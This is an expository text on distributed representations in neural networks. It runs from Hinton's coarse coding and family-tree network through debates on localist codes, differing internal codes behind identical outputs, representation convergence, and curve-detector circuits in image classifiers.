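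A computer's memory stores each item at an address, but people can often recall someone from a description, such as "an actor, intelligent, a politician", even if one of the clues is wrong. In a distributed memory, the clues turn on some units, which influence the others until the whole pattern is stable, much as a Boltzmann machine settles into a state of low energy. The pattern does not exist anywhere while it is inactive, so the network recreates it from weights that also store other patterns. Rogers and McClelland (2014), in *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*, conclude that remembering is always partly a reconstruction, shaped by many experiences besides the one remembered.

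### Accuracy from broadly tuned units

Hinton and colleagues showed that a group of units that each respond to many things can carry more precise information than the same number of narrowly tuned units, even though each broadly tuned unit seems imprecise on its own. They called this scheme coarse coding.

A feature with *k* continuous parameters can be represented as a point in a *k*-dimensional space. A dot in a plane has two parameters, and a short edge in three-dimensional space has six if the code also includes its orientation and where it ends. Each of *n* units has a receptive field, here a ball of radius *r*, and is on when the feature's point lies inside it. The centres of the fields lie at random throughout the space.

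Accuracy is the number of different patterns that the units produce as the point moves a fixed distance along a straight line. The pattern changes each time the point crosses the edge of a field. The line passes through every field whose centre lies within a distance *r* of it, so accuracy is proportional to the number of such centres. In a plane, they fill a strip of width 2*r*. In *k* dimensions, they fill a cylinder whose cross-section has *k* − 1 dimensions and a size proportional to rᵏ⁻¹. Therefore

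accuracy ∝ n rᵏ⁻¹

where ∝ means "is proportional to". With six parameters, doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵, or 32, without any more units.

A local code divides the space into *n* small, non-overlapping zones, with one unit for each. If the zones form a grid, there are only n^(1/k) along each side, so accuracy grows as the *k*-th root of *n*. In six dimensions, a million units distinguish 10 positions along a line, and distinguishing 20 takes 64 million. The difference is already large in a plane, where a hundred units in a square grid distinguish 10 positions along a side. If the units instead have circular fields whose radius is a fifth of the side, a line meets about 40 fields and crosses about 80 edges, ignoring border effects.

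In *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, Hinton explains that dividing a space finely takes a lot of boundary, and a large field has more boundary than a small one. This gain disappears in one dimension, because an interval has two ends however long it is. Units with large fields can also carry more information, because they are on more often than the units of a fine local code. A unit that is on half the time can convey one bit, while a unit that is on 1% of the time conveys about 0.08 bits.

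### Crowding, neighbours and binding

Coarse coding, like superposition, needs sparse features. When several dots fall within the same fields, the active units no longer show where each dot is. The code locates a single point more accurately but loses resolution, the ability to tell close points apart. Hinton and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, making the fields about as wide as the distance between features that are present at the same time.

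The rest of the network must also be able to use the code. Neighbouring points turn on nearly the same units, so they have nearly the same effect on any unit that adds up those activations. This is harmless if the right response to each point is close to the average of the right responses to its neighbours, as in most spatial tasks at a fine enough scale, but it is a serious problem if one point requires a response that would be wrong for the next.

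A code also has to represent which properties belong together, which is known as the binding problem. Suppose one group of units represents a dot's horizontal position and another represents its vertical position. Dots at (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) then turn on the same four units as dots at (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁). Similarly, separate units for colour and shape cannot distinguish a yellow triangle and a blue circle from a blue triangle and a yellow circle.

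The problem remains even if only one dot appears at a time. Suppose a unit should respond to (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) but not to the crossed pairs. Let a₁ and a₂ be its weights from the two horizontal units, b₁ and b₂ its weights from the two vertical ones, and θ its threshold. Then a₁ + b₁ and a₂ + b₂ must both exceed θ, so the sum of the four weights must exceed 2θ. But a₁ + b₂ and a₂ + b₁ must not exceed θ, so the same sum can be at most 2θ, and no choice of weights satisfies both conditions.

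The remedy is to use units that respond to combinations. The circular fields of the coarse code already do this because each covers a joint range of horizontal and vertical positions. One unit for every combination would also work, but this requires many units and is often unnecessary. For example, a toy language might have only two words, "wig" and "leg", among all the strings that start with *w* or *l*, continue with *i* or *e*, and end with *g* or *f*. A network can recognise these words using units for "wi" and "le" and one for the last letter.

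Sentences raise the same difficulty, because "John hit Mary" and "Mary hit John" contain the same people and the same action. Hinton and colleagues proposed patterns for combinations of an identity and a role, such as John as the one who hits. The pattern for a whole sentence would be the sum of these patterns, plus some features of its own. But John would have a different pattern in each role, so the network would need a way to translate between them.

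### Arbitrary pairings and damage

Overlap seems least useful when similar things need unrelated responses. For example, one can predict almost nothing about a short word's meaning from its spelling. Hinton and colleagues considered a network in which letters activate intermediate units, which then activate components of meaning. Each intermediate unit responds to a set of words and supports every component that occurs in the meaning of any of them. A component becomes active only if all the active intermediate units support it.

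The correct components always pass this test, but a wrong one can pass by accident. Let *p* be the proportion of words whose meaning contains the component, *w* the number of words in each set, and *u* the number of intermediate units that each word activates. A given set contains no word with the wrong component with a probability of (1 − p)ʷ⁻¹, so the component passes all *u* tests with a probability of

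f = [1 − (1 − p)ʷ⁻¹]ᵘ

If each word activates 100 intermediate units and each unit responds to 200 words, the network needs half as many intermediate units as words. A component that occurs in 1% of meanings then appears by mistake about 5 times in 10 million. If each unit responds to 400 words instead, the network needs only a quarter as many units as words, but the error probability rises to 16%.

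They also trained a small network of stochastic units on 20 three-letter strings with randomly chosen meanings. It had 30 letter units, 20 intermediate units and 30 meaning units, and after long training it produced the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Each word could have had its own intermediate unit, but each unit became part of the code for many words. Removing one intermediate unit usually caused slightly more errors on several words and did not wipe out any single word. In 10,000 tests with one unit removed, the network made 140 errors, 83 of which gave exactly the meaning of another word. Connections among the meaning units tended to pull an incomplete pattern towards a familiar one.

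When Hinton and colleagues added noise to the connections of the intermediate units, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 64.3%. With retraining, the network improved much faster than it had from the same accuracy during its original training. Accuracy also improved on words left out of the retraining, although their meanings were unrelated to those of the retrained words. Since every weight helps to store every word, retraining on some words removes noise that affects the rest. A network with a separate unit for each word would not show this recovery.

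### Two families and 104 facts

The 1986 chapter identified choosing the patterns as the hard problem. Earlier demonstrations of generalisation had depended on experimenters picking suitably similar patterns by hand. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) had the network learn the patterns during training.

His data were two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, each with 12 people in three generations. Twelve relations, such as father, niece and aunt, connect the people and yield 104 facts. The network receives a person and a relation and has to turn on the output unit for everyone who has that relation to the person. Given Colin and "aunt", it should turn on two units, because Colin has two aunts.

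The input has one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each of the 12 relations. The person units feed a group of 6 hidden units, and the relation units feed another 6. Both groups feed a central layer of 12 units, followed by a layer of 6 and an output layer with one unit per person. All pairs of people are equally different in the input, so any similarity between their hidden patterns must come from the training facts. Hinton trained the network on 100 facts with back-propagation, which calculates how each weight affects the error. After 1,500 passes through the facts, every correct output unit was above 0.8 and every other output unit was below 0.2.

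Hinton then examined the weights from the people to their 6 hidden units. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another represented generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and a third represented the branch of the family. The input contained none of these properties. Most of the units did not represent nationality, so each English person had nearly the same pattern as the Italian in the same position, and what the network learned about one family also affected its answers about the other.

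No unit in this group encoded a person's sex. Every relation in the set already determines the sex of the answer, so the sex of the person in the question is irrelevant. One of the hidden units for relations encoded the sex of the answer. Hinton expected that a relation like "spouse" would have created more pressure to represent the sex of the first person. The network's features therefore reflect the questions it had to answer rather than a general description of the people.

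Hinton tested the four remaining facts on two networks trained from different random weights. One network answered all four correctly and the other answered three. An answer counted as correct if only the right output unit was above 0.5. Eight answers are too few to estimate a success rate, but direct associations between people could not have produced the correct ones, because the person in each test question had appeared in training only with other answers. In the four tests Hinton displayed, the network also slightly activated the equivalent person in the other family, which is the kind of interference that overlapping patterns should cause.

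Two features of the experiment limit how far its finding of interpretable units generalises. Hinton shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update to make the weights easier to interpret. He noted that this can split one job between two units with half-sized weights, because two half-sized weights have a smaller sum of squares than one full-sized weight. The published weight diagram shows only one trained network, so readers cannot tell from it whether the second network had the same units.

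As Rogers and McClelland recount, Jeff Elman obtained a related result in 1990 by training a network to predict the next word in short sentences. Each word had an arbitrary input pattern. The hidden patterns for verbs came to resemble one another, and so did those for nouns. Among the nouns, words for animate things formed one cluster and words for inanimate things another. Elman gave the network no explicit information about grammar or meaning, but both help to predict the next word.

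### Three descriptions of the family network

The hidden units fit the description of feature detectors. *Learning to See Analogies* (2020), a study of how connectionist networks learn analogies, summarises the result in those terms, saying that the network discovered nationality, generation and family branch. Hinton also gave a description that avoids the question of whether a network understands what "old" means. Each unit divides the 24 people into two sets, according to whether it is active for them. In a good code, these divisions make the regularities of the domain easy to state.

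The weights loosely fit the description of inference. In Hinton's example of a "micro-inference", a unit becomes active when the first person is old and the relation requires both people to be the same age, as "husband" does in these families. The unit can then activate "old" in the code for the answer. If the network learns enough about a new person, Jane, to represent her as old, it will predict that her husband is old too. Generation and branch are also latent variables, since they help explain which facts occur but never appear in the data.

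The experiment does not test the stricter claim that activations encode a posterior. The family facts are certain, so the correct probabilities are all 0 or 1. Training also treated any output above 0.8 for a correct answer as having no error, so an activation of 0.8 does not mean a probability of 80%.

Finally, the code for people is distributed, since the network represents each person as a pattern over six units that it also uses to represent other people. All three descriptions hold because one concerns what single units respond to, another what the weights do, and the third how the network represents a person. They would conflict with a claim that each person has their own hidden unit in this group, which is false because there are 24 people and only six units.

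### The localist objection

Hinton and colleagues acknowledged that it is "hard to make a clean distinction" between distributed codes and local codes with spreading activation, since in both cases thinking of one concept turns on many units. The main difference they found is that a local code has one unit that serves as a handle for the concept. This makes it easier to attach a name to the concept and easier for the network's designer to know what the parts stand for. In his lecture, Hinton compared the word "distributed" to "moving", because both describe a relation to something else. The hidden units in the family network, for example, are a roughly local code for generation and a distributed code for people.

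Page (2000) argued in *Connectionist modelling in psychology* that a localist model can contain distributed representations as long as it also has local ones, and that such a model can reproduce many properties of fully distributed networks. *Localist representations and theoretical clarity* (2000), a commentary on Page's article, made interpretation the central issue, arguing that distributed codes are normally too opaque to contribute much to psychology. Hinton's family network weakens this claim because he could interpret several of its units, although weight decay and a very small domain helped.

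The biological side of the debate concerns "grandmother cells", hypothetical neurons that each code for one familiar person, word or object. Jeffrey Bowers defended them in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009). He argued that a grandmother cell must code for only one thing but can respond to several. In a well-known model of reading, for example, the input "blur" partly activates the unit for "blue", although that unit codes only for "blue".

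Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, went further and claimed that local codes are widespread in the brain. He defined a local unit as one whose activity has a meaning regardless of what other units are doing. His most striking evidence came from an experiment by Moran Cerf and colleagues on people with epilepsy. In each patient, they found four neurons that responded selectively to four different images. They then overlaid two of the images, and the patient tried to bring one forward by thinking about it while the neurons' firing rates controlled the display. Patients succeeded in 596 of 864 trials. The experimenters could therefore read a patient's choice from a few selected cells, but the result doesn't show that any cell stood for one thing alone, because the display depended on a comparison between cells and the cells had been chosen with a small set of images.

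Plaut and McClelland's reply to Bowers, *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, made a similar point, that an experimenter would have to test a neuron on everything to prove that it responds to only one thing. They cited an estimate that a familiar object activates about 2 in every 1,000 neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, and that each neuron responds to between 50 and 150 objects. They also rejected the idea that distributed codes must use many active units at once. In the networks they favour, tasks in which similar inputs need similar outputs tend to produce dense patterns of activity, while tasks that pair inputs with outputs arbitrarily tend to produce sparse ones.

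Their deeper objection concerns what counts as one thing when assigning units. A grandmother is a single person, but people meet a particular slice of toast only once and still recognise it as toast. A single unit for all toast would ignore differences that sometimes matter. But if every slice had its own unit, recognising the next slice would depend on many units together, and the knowledge would no longer be local. Bowers points out in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* that the theory was only ever about familiar items. That answers the objection about new slices, but a localist still has to say which familiar categories get a unit.

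Part of the dispute is about labels. Roy uses the same model of reading as Plaut and McClelland, with a layer of letter units below a layer of word units, and they agree about what the units do. Each letter unit responds to many words. Roy still calls these units local because each has a meaning of its own, while Plaut and McClelland call the letter layer local for letters and distributed for words.

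Plaut and McClelland also separate activity from knowledge, which leads to a testable difference. Many units may be active for a word even when the knowledge about it lies in the connections of one. Removing the unit for "time" from the reading model stops the network from treating "time" as a word. In the 1986 network with random meanings, removing an intermediate unit usually made several words slightly less reliable.

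## Networks with the same outputs and different internal codes

Hinton's second family network may have used a different code from the one whose weights he published, because a network's outputs don't determine much of its internal code. This is easiest to see in a linear network, where we can derive many codes for the same function with a few lines of algebra.

### One function, many codes

In a linear network, each unit outputs its weighted sum without passing it through a further function. Let W₁ be the matrix (the table of weights) from the inputs *x* to the hidden units *h*, and W₂ the matrix from the hidden units to the output *y*. Then

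h = W₁x and y = W₂h = W₂W₁x

Now take any invertible matrix G, meaning one that another matrix, G⁻¹, exactly undoes. Replace W₁ by GW₁ and W₂ by W₂G⁻¹. The hidden vector changes from *h* to G*h*, but the output is still

(W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁)x = W₂W₁x

G can rotate, stretch or shear the hidden code, and no test of inputs and outputs will detect the change.

Suppose the task is to compute y = x₁ + x₂ with two hidden units. The four networks in the table all compute this sum exactly. The third column gives the sum of the squares of all six weights. The fourth gives the cosine of the angle between the hidden vectors for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The last column gives the approximate squared error when every weight is off by a small random amount with variance s², for independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1.

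| Hidden units | Output weights | Sum of squared weights | Cosine | Error from noisy weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 and 1 | 4 | 0 | 6s² |
| x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ | 1 and 0 | 5 | 0 | 6s² |
| x₁ + x₂ and x₂ | 1 and 0 | 4 | 0.71 | 5s² |
| 0.84(x₁ + x₂) and an idle unit | 1.19 and 0 | 2.83 | 1 | 4.2s² |

Describing the hidden units as detectors for x₁ and x₂ would be right for the first network but wrong for the second, whose hidden units compute the sum and the difference, although its output uses only the sum. Both codes solve the task equally well. A penalty on squared weights, such as the weight decay in Hinton's family network, is smaller for the first network than for the second, and smaller still for a network that keeps only the sum. If a hidden unit carries c(x₁ + x₂), its output weight must be 1/c, so the squared weights add up to 2c² + 1/c². The minimum is 2√2, or about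 2.83, at c ≈ 0.84.

Two units that each carry 0.59(x₁ + x₂), with output weights of 0.84, also have a total of 2.83. So this penalty determines what information the hidden layer keeps, but not whether one unit or several carry it.

ReLU units remove most of this freedom. The next layer can undo G only if applying G before the ReLU has the same effect as applying it after. This is true of reordering the units or rescaling them by positive factors, but not of the quarter-turn in the earlier example. Rescaling works because ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z) for any positive α, so multiplying a unit's incoming weights by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the output unchanged.

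This restriction has exceptions. Units that stay positive on all the data act like linear units on that data, so one can mix them in the same way. One can also add idle units or split a unit into two copies, each with half the outgoing weight. More importantly, the restriction applies only to exact changes to one network's code, so separately trained ReLU networks may still solve a task in unrelated ways. Special axes also need not be meaningful, which is why experimenters have compared the units of image classifiers with rotated directions.

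### What noise and weight penalties add

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived all the optimal solutions for two-layer linear networks with enough hidden units. They compared codes using a representational similarity matrix, a table of the dot products between the hidden vectors for every pair of inputs. In one task, the network received random vectors that stood for items and had to output each item's place in a hierarchy. They could choose an optimal solution whose hidden vectors formed the outline of an elephant. Its similarity matrix was highly structured, but the structure was unrelated to the hierarchy.

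Among solutions with the smallest sum of squared weights, the training data fix the similarity matrix completely, although the hidden vectors can still be rotated or reflected. In the hierarchy task, this matrix mixed the similarities among the inputs with those among the targets. Minimising the size of the hidden activations and output weights instead produced a matrix that followed the hierarchy.

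In the example above, adding noise of variance σ² to each input adds 2σ² to the squared error of each of the four networks, because the damage from input noise depends only on the overall function. The damage from noise in the weights also depends on the internal code, as the last column of the table shows. Braun and colleagues proved that, with suitably scaled weight noise, the most robust solutions have the smallest hidden activations and output weights. They also proved that good performance on new data does not constrain a linear network's code in this way. A model can therefore generalise perfectly and still have hidden similarities unrelated to its task.

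They then studied a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units, trained to classify handwritten digits. They optimised its weights further until its activations on 1,024 training images resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing any predicted label on the training set. This result is weaker than the linear one, because the outputs can change without changing the labels. They also applied transformations that preserve the outputs exactly, such as rescaling units and adding idle ones. These transformations could also hide the task structure, but they made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights. Duplicating units did less harm, because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

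### Evolved and trained image networks

If many codes produce the same output, how a network was trained may determine which one it uses. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, examined this with networks that each draw one picture. Each network receives a pixel's horizontal and vertical position, its distance from the centre and a constant, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running it on every pixel produces the picture. Plotting a hidden unit's activation at each pixel also produces a picture, which shows the unit's response to every input.

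Three of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the program produced the next generation by altering weights and occasionally adding units or connections. Over many generations, without a target image, users arrived at pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple. Kumar and colleagues converted each evolved network into a standard layered one that performs the same computation. For each, they then trained a network of the same shape from random weights, using 100,000 steps of gradient descent, to reproduce the same picture.

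The copies looked practically identical to the originals, but the hidden units that produced them differed. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and some units corresponded to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units showed irregular patchworks with fine detail unrelated to a skull, and symmetry appeared only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of code *fractured*, because separate mechanisms handle what could be a single regularity, and *entangled*, because properties that should vary independently change together. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

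They also varied one weight at a time. In the evolved skull network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. In the evolved apple network, changing a single weight swung the stem around the top of the fruit. In the trained networks, changing a weight usually distorted the whole picture and broke its symmetry. The published examples are the most favourable for both kinds of network, though Kumar and colleagues tried to keep them representative and released the complete set.

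Units are only one choice of axes, so the trained network might contain an orderly code along other directions. To check, Kumar and colleagues displayed each layer's principal components, the perpendicular directions along which its activations vary most. These looked slightly more orderly than the units, but far less so than the evolved network. The researchers also changed weights along random directions, and the two kinds of network still differed. These checks make a simple rotation unlikely to explain the difference, but they do not cover every possible change of axes. Networks with only ReLU units had similarly disordered codes.

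It is less clear that gradient descent is the cause. Earlier work cited by Kumar and colleagues used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce a fixed target picture, and it produced larger networks than the human breeders had. This suggests that working towards a fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradients. Wiring also matters. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's special wiring, randomised its other weights and trained it by gradient descent. Some of its hidden units became symmetric. They obtained similar results by repeatedly removing units that duplicated others in the same layer and retraining, which reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343.

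Do and colleagues replaced judgement by eye with a score. They changed each nonzero weight slightly and used a vision-language model to judge whether the picture still showed the same object. The score was the proportion of weights that passed this test. Three standard pruning methods scored zero, and their own method scored higher. One weakness is that a weight with almost no effect also passes, so the score rewards robustness as well as a sensible division into parts.

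Human taste may explain some of the tidiness. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), vision-language models replaced Picbreeder's users. The resulting skull network was much less fractured than the trained ones, but no single weight opened a mouth or an eye. Gradient descent can also learn a shared code, as it did in Hinton's family network, which used nearly the same patterns for English and Italian relatives in the same position in their family trees. That network had to represent 24 people with six units and learned two trees with the same structure, whereas nothing in the skull task required the two halves of the face to share weights.

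### Whether the difference matters

A fractured code does not affect a network's current outputs, so any harm must appear when the network changes. Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested this in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* by retraining networks on part of their input and measuring the damage to the rest. Their simplest case was the function |x|, which two ReLU units compute exactly as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Changing a later weight that multiplies this sum changes the slope on both sides of zero. A network trained on examples of |x| may instead use different weights for each side.

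Lehman and Stanley trained both kinds of network only on positive values of *x*, moving the slope from 1 to 0.25 in small steps and back, 20 times. They then measured the error on negative values, where the original function should have returned. The hand-built networks forgot much less than the trained ones. But they forgot more when the new target was a sawtooth wave, which does not share the symmetry. They also lost some of their advantage when the slope changed in one large step.

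The same pattern appeared in the Picbreeder networks. After 30 cycles of training to open and close the skull's mouth, with training only on that region, the evolved network still drew a recognisable face, while the trained one had degraded. Training them to paint an X on one side of the skull damaged both. Most of the target pictures were made by changing a single weight in the evolved network, which might have made the changes easier for it to learn and reverse, but Lehman and Stanley found that this weight was not among those that changed most. The evolved network also kept its advantage on two targets made by an image-editing model, a smaller nose and a different open mouth, although not every such target worked equally well.

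Two of the original authors, who ran these experiments, also worked on *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), an attempt to improve the codes of trained networks. In it, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues trained a second network to compress the first network's hidden activations, and penalised the first when they were hard to compress. On the butterfly picture, this produced more regular hidden patterns. They also trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, where good performance on unseen problems usually comes long after the model has fitted its training examples. With the penalty, the median run reached 99% accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth as many transformer training steps as with weight decay alone. Gradient descent can therefore reach more regular codes if the loss penalises irregular ones.

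Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models also have fractured codes, but their evidence is mostly behavioural. In three trials of each problem, GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this error. GPT-3 may have two separate adding mechanisms, but its failure could equally come from a single mechanism that receives poor input in some contexts. GPT-4's success does not show that it has a single mechanism, as the trained skull demonstrates. The picture networks show that codes of very different quality can produce the same outputs, but not how common each kind is in models trained on varied data.

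### Simple features take up more of the code

Even when a network computes two features equally well, one can dominate its activations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer network to compute two properties of strings of 32 binary inputs, with a separate output for each. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The trained network computed both perfectly on new strings, and both played the same role in the output.

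To measure how much of the last hidden layer each feature occupied, the experimenters predicted the layer's activations from the feature's value and calculated the share of the variance that this explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the experiment in which the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. Part of the gap arose because the network learned the easy feature first, and the gap narrowed when the experimenters trained the hard feature first. The rest arose because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on by checking that at least one is on but not both, or by checking separately for each input being on alone. These methods produce different activations. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature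 first and also counted every pattern among its inputs, the gap disappeared.

Variance is a poor measure of a feature's importance because the next layer can compensate for scale. Suppose a layer represents two independent features, each taking the value 1 or −1, along perpendicular vectors, and the first vector is three times as long as the second. The first feature then accounts for 90% of the variance, but the next layer can recover both equally well by using weights of 1/3 and 1. Principal component analysis would show the first feature prominently and could miss the second.

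The same problem affects comparisons between networks. Lampinen and colleagues found that a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature, and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Networks trained on the same hard tasks could even look less like one another than like networks trained on easy tasks. The biases appeared in several architectures, though particular combinations of architecture, optimiser and task could reverse them.

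### The claim that large models converge

Although networks with the same outputs can have different internal codes, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the codes of different models are becoming more alike. They report that as vision models and language models grow, the distances between data points in their representations become more similar, even when a vision model is compared with a language model. They hypothesize that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms.

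Their main measure is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. Take *n* matched inputs, such as pictures and their captions. For each input *i*, find the *k* other inputs whose vectors are closest to it in the first model (the set Aᵢ) and the *k* closest in the second (Bᵢ). The score is the average proportion that the two sets share:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

A score of 1 means that every input has the same nearest neighbours in both models. Rotating or uniformly enlarging a code leaves the score unchanged, but other invertible changes can alter it. In the first network for x₁ + x₂, the input (1, 0) is closer to (2, 0) than to (0, 1). In the network that keeps only the sum, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same hidden vector. With these three inputs and k = 1, the nearest neighbour of (1, 0) is therefore (2, 0) in the first network and (0, 1) in the second, although both networks compute the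 same function.

The overlap score also depends on the number of inputs. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 pairs, two unrelated codes would overlap by about 1%. In a larger set, each input's nearest neighbours are much closer to it, so a high score requires the two codes to match in finer detail. Two models may both group pictures and captions of dogs together but differ in which two dogs they place closest, so a high score on a small set may not hold on a large one.

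A second problem is that some similarity scores rise with the size of the models even when the codes are unrelated. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, corrects for this by shuffling one model's inputs so that they no longer match the other's, and comparing the real score with the shuffled ones. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), this correction largely removed the upward trend for measures that compare whole codes, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the two models' full tables of similarities between inputs. The trend survived for nearest-neighbour measures. As models grew, their codes became more alike in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart those inputs were. The two groups of measures also differ in what they compare, so these results may not show that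 convergence is local rather than global.

Untrained networks provide another baseline. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports an average CKA similarity of 0.864 between models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. Similarity between trained models therefore doesn't by itself show that training made them more alike, because a shared architecture can produce greater similarity without training. These figures do not refute Huh and colleagues, whose claim is about the trend as models improve. The same study found convergence mainly in the layers that process the input, and most strongly on hard problems where the models' reasoning failed.

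Researchers disagree about how much of the hypothesis is correct. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus about what the models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations, and that the hypothesis needs a criterion for what a representation is about. The distinction between vehicle and content also applies here, because two models can group the same pictures together by different properties.

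Networks can converge on similar internal codes, even though a linear network's outputs leave its code free to vary, if training favours some codes over others. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that in deep linear networks, most solutions that minimise the original loss have unaligned codes, but the solutions that minimise a loss modelling the finite steps of stochastic gradient descent have codes that agree up to a rotation. This agreement fits the distributed description, in which meaning lies in the relations between patterns, but it does not give the models a common list of features. Even for a single model, sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds produce partly different lists.

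## Single units and directions in image classifiers

The networks trained with gradient descent to draw a skull or an apple had irregular hidden units, but each network learned only one picture. Classifiers that learn from more than a million photographs often contain units that respond to things people can name, such as curves, wheels or beds. Researchers disagree about what these units show, because a random direction in activation space might look just as meaningful as a unit, and a network might classify equally well without any units that respond to nameable things.

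### Features and the weights between them

Most of the classifiers in this debate are convolutional networks. Each unit applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, so it produces a map of activations instead of a single number. Researchers usually count the whole map as one unit because it responds to the same pattern wherever the pattern occurs. The connection between two units in neighbouring layers is also a grid, with one weight for each position of the earlier unit's activation relative to the later unit's.

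In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues made the strongest case that these networks combine features. They studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories, and made three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that features are the basic elements of neural networks and correspond to directions in activation space, often to single units. The second is that weights connect features into "circuits" that people can understand. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

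Their simplest circuit detects curves. One of the earlier layers has a family of ten units that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each in a different orientation. The layer before it has simpler curve detectors, which connect to this family through 5 × 5 grids of weights. When a simple detector and a later one have the same orientation, the positive weights between them lie along a curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. The later unit therefore adds up short pieces of curve along the path of a longer one. Simple detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. The pattern of weights rotates with the orientation that each later unit detects.

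The car detector lies several layers deeper. Units for windows, car bodies and wheels excite it, but their effect depends on position. Windows excite it at the top and wheels at the bottom. In a simplified version with made-up weights, windows contribute 2 at the top and −1 at the bottom, wheels contribute −1 at the top and 2 at the bottom, and the bias is −3. An upright car gives 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. Windows alone at the top give −1 and an upside-down car gives −5, and ReLU turns both into zero. The unit responds to an arrangement of parts, which separate units for "window" and "wheel" could not represent without information about position.

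A third circuit in InceptionV1 recognises dogs' heads. Over three layers, it has separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, and each pathway inhibits the other. A later unit responds to heads facing either way. This surprised Olah and colleagues, because a network could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

Weights of this kind are better evidence than a collection of pictures that excite a unit, because they lead to predictions. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit it, or to build it themselves. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand, and its responses approximated those of the learned units across a range of radii and orientations.

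The evidence for the third claim was weaker. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four image classifiers, but described this evidence as anecdotal and limited to a few simple features. They also did not test the inferential description, which would require knowing how often windows and wheels appear in images with and without a car.

### What one curve detector responds to

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) separately tested each part of the claim that a unit detects curves. The unit should respond to curves themselves rather than to something that accompanies them, respond to many kinds of curves, and have no other significant function. They examined one of the ten units in the most detail.

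The experimenters first adjusted an image repeatedly to make the unit more active. This always produced a curve, even when they set the procedure to favour varied images. They then drew artificial curves, the most effective of which raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Sharp angles activated the unit less, but the activation rose as the experimenters rounded the angles into arcs. Colour and brightness made little difference.

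The results for photographs were less clear. Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing the activations, according to whether they contained a suitable curve. Patches that strongly activated the unit nearly always contained one, but strong activations are rare. The unit is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the weak activations came from patches where he had noticed no curve.

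The researchers therefore weighted each activation by its size, so that an activation of 10 that occurs once in 1,000 cases counts as much as an activation of 1 that occurs once in 100. Curves and imperfect curves then accounted for 55% of the total. The researchers attributed the rest to noise and to faint curves that the labeller had missed. To support this, they visualised which activity in the previous layer had driven the unit. That check is not fully independent, because it shows what excites the earlier units, and many of those are themselves curve detectors. The 55% figure is consistent with the unit being a curve detector, but it does not rule out some other minor function.

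Two further findings complicate the label "curve detector". The detector is fragile, since barely visible changes to an artificial curve could move its activation by several standard deviations. In the next layer, one unit seemed to detect upward curves but also responded at two other angles. In photographs, it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, so "tilted circle" described it better than "curve".

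### Random directions and network dissection

Several years before the circuits work, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues questioned whether single units deserve this attention in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Researchers commonly interpreted a unit by finding the images *x* that activated it most, which are those with the largest value of φ(x)·eᵢ. Here φ(x) is the layer's activation vector, and eᵢ is a vector with a 1 for unit *i* and 0 for every other unit. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random vector *v*.

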